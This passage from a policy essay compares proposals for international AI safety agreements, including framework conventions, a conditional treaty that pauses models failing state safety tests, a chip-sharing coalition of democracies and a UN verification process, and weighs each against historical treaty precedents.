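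Similarly, the earlier *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed a new organisation that would begin as a forum for debate and gain regulatory powers as support grew. The United Nations' Global Dialogue is now such a forum, but governments have not given it any powers.

Villalobos and Maas themselves warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They would therefore include strong obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. But states may agree most easily on duties they already meet, and such duties would have little depth.

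*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) suggests other safeguards too. The convention could list its future protocols and set deadlines for negotiating them, create a body to check compliance, and offer members economic benefits such as market access. These steps would help, but negotiators can miss deadlines, as they did in the plastics talks. If members had to adopt each protocol by consensus, a few reluctant states could still prevent the others from using the convention to go further.

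### A pause that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues prefer what they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Public safety institutes would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make sure the developer paused. Both the United States and China would need to join, and ideally the treaty would cover military models too. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives for other states to join.

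Two governments that disagree about the danger might both accept such a treaty, one because it expects the tests to stop dangerous models and the other because it expects its own models to pass. But their disagreement would return as soon as a test went badly for one of them.

Scholefield and colleagues note that the British institute has said its tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. The home country's institute may also be the only one with the security clearance to examine a model closely, so China might have to trust American verdicts on American models, and vice versa.

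The paper proposes using more kinds of evidence, including audits of a company's security and management, and considering giving inspections to an international body. The institutes would choose the level of compute at which testing begins. That choice may be difficult, since four earlier proposals reviewed in the paper set their thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

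### Democracies first

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would start with democracies. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes a coalition that shares advanced chips and chip-making machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules and help defend one another. Countries that are less natural allies could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally every country would join.

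This proposal is the closest to sequential construction, because the founders are like-minded, admission has conditions and members get an exclusive benefit. But each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Members would also have to reject the use of AI for repression, which would probably keep China out for the foreseeable future. Amodei therefore relies more on staying ahead of China than on reaching an agreement with it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the plan because it competes with the Chinese developers that would lose access to chips, although the argument could still be right.

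In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a response published by the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects that AI risks do not stop at a coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, would endanger members and non-members alike. Ryan argues that checks are needed where the risks are, even in countries that are not trusted friends. Ryan also criticises the essay for presenting developing countries only as recipients of benefits, though many have weak health systems and poor defences against cyberattacks.

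Amodei's proposal contains a partial reply. Allies can start sooner, and the benefits of membership may draw others in. If others stay out, he argues, the coalition will still be in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive governments. That advantage might deter an attack, but it would not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

Ryan would rather start a process in the United Nations General Assembly to work out how to verify compliance with frontier AI rules. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He admits that the failure of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 counts against his proposal, but sees it as a reason to start designing inspections early. He does not explain why the United States or China would give such a body power over their leading companies.

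Ryan also points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty included rivals as well as friends. But two superpowers wrote much of it and exempted themselves from its main prohibition. This makes the treaty better evidence that many states will join an agreement than that they need to help shape its rules. In that respect, it supports MIRI's council of two at least as well as Ryan's more inclusive process.

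### Precedents and untested assumptions

Each proposal has some historical support, but each also depends on something that governments have never done.

| Proposal | Closest precedent | What nobody has tried |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's council of two | American and Soviet leadership on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two rivals limiting their own leading industry and its research |
| Certification of countries | Trade restrictions in the ozone and tuna agreements | Import bans on anything made with AI |
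| Framework convention | The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol | Strict AI protocols with no cheap substitute for the banned activity |
| Conditional treaty | Joint model tests by the British and American institutes | A government pausing its leading developer because of a treaty |
| Coalition of democracies | The growth of the European Union | A major rival changing its political system to get chips |

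The best-supported assumption is that states will join an agreement to get something they cannot easily obtain elsewhere. States have joined past agreements to get access to reactors and fuel, ozone-depleting chemicals and tuna markets. The "Secure Chips Agreement", a narrower plan than MIRI's, would rely almost entirely on this incentive. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed this agreement to apply the non-proliferation model to the most advanced AI chips.

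Scher and colleagues cite the controls that Western countries coordinated during the Cold War on exports of semiconductors and other goods to the communist bloc. Those controls show that allies can restrict such trade together, but they were meant to hold the bloc back rather than persuade it to join.

The evidence on force also supports MIRI's draft less than it first appears to. The draft cites the cyberattack that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Iran was much weaker than the countries that attacked it, and it suspended cooperation with inspectors after the strikes. Threats of such attacks might deter a small state from building a banned data centre, but neither the United States nor China could safely carry them out against the other.
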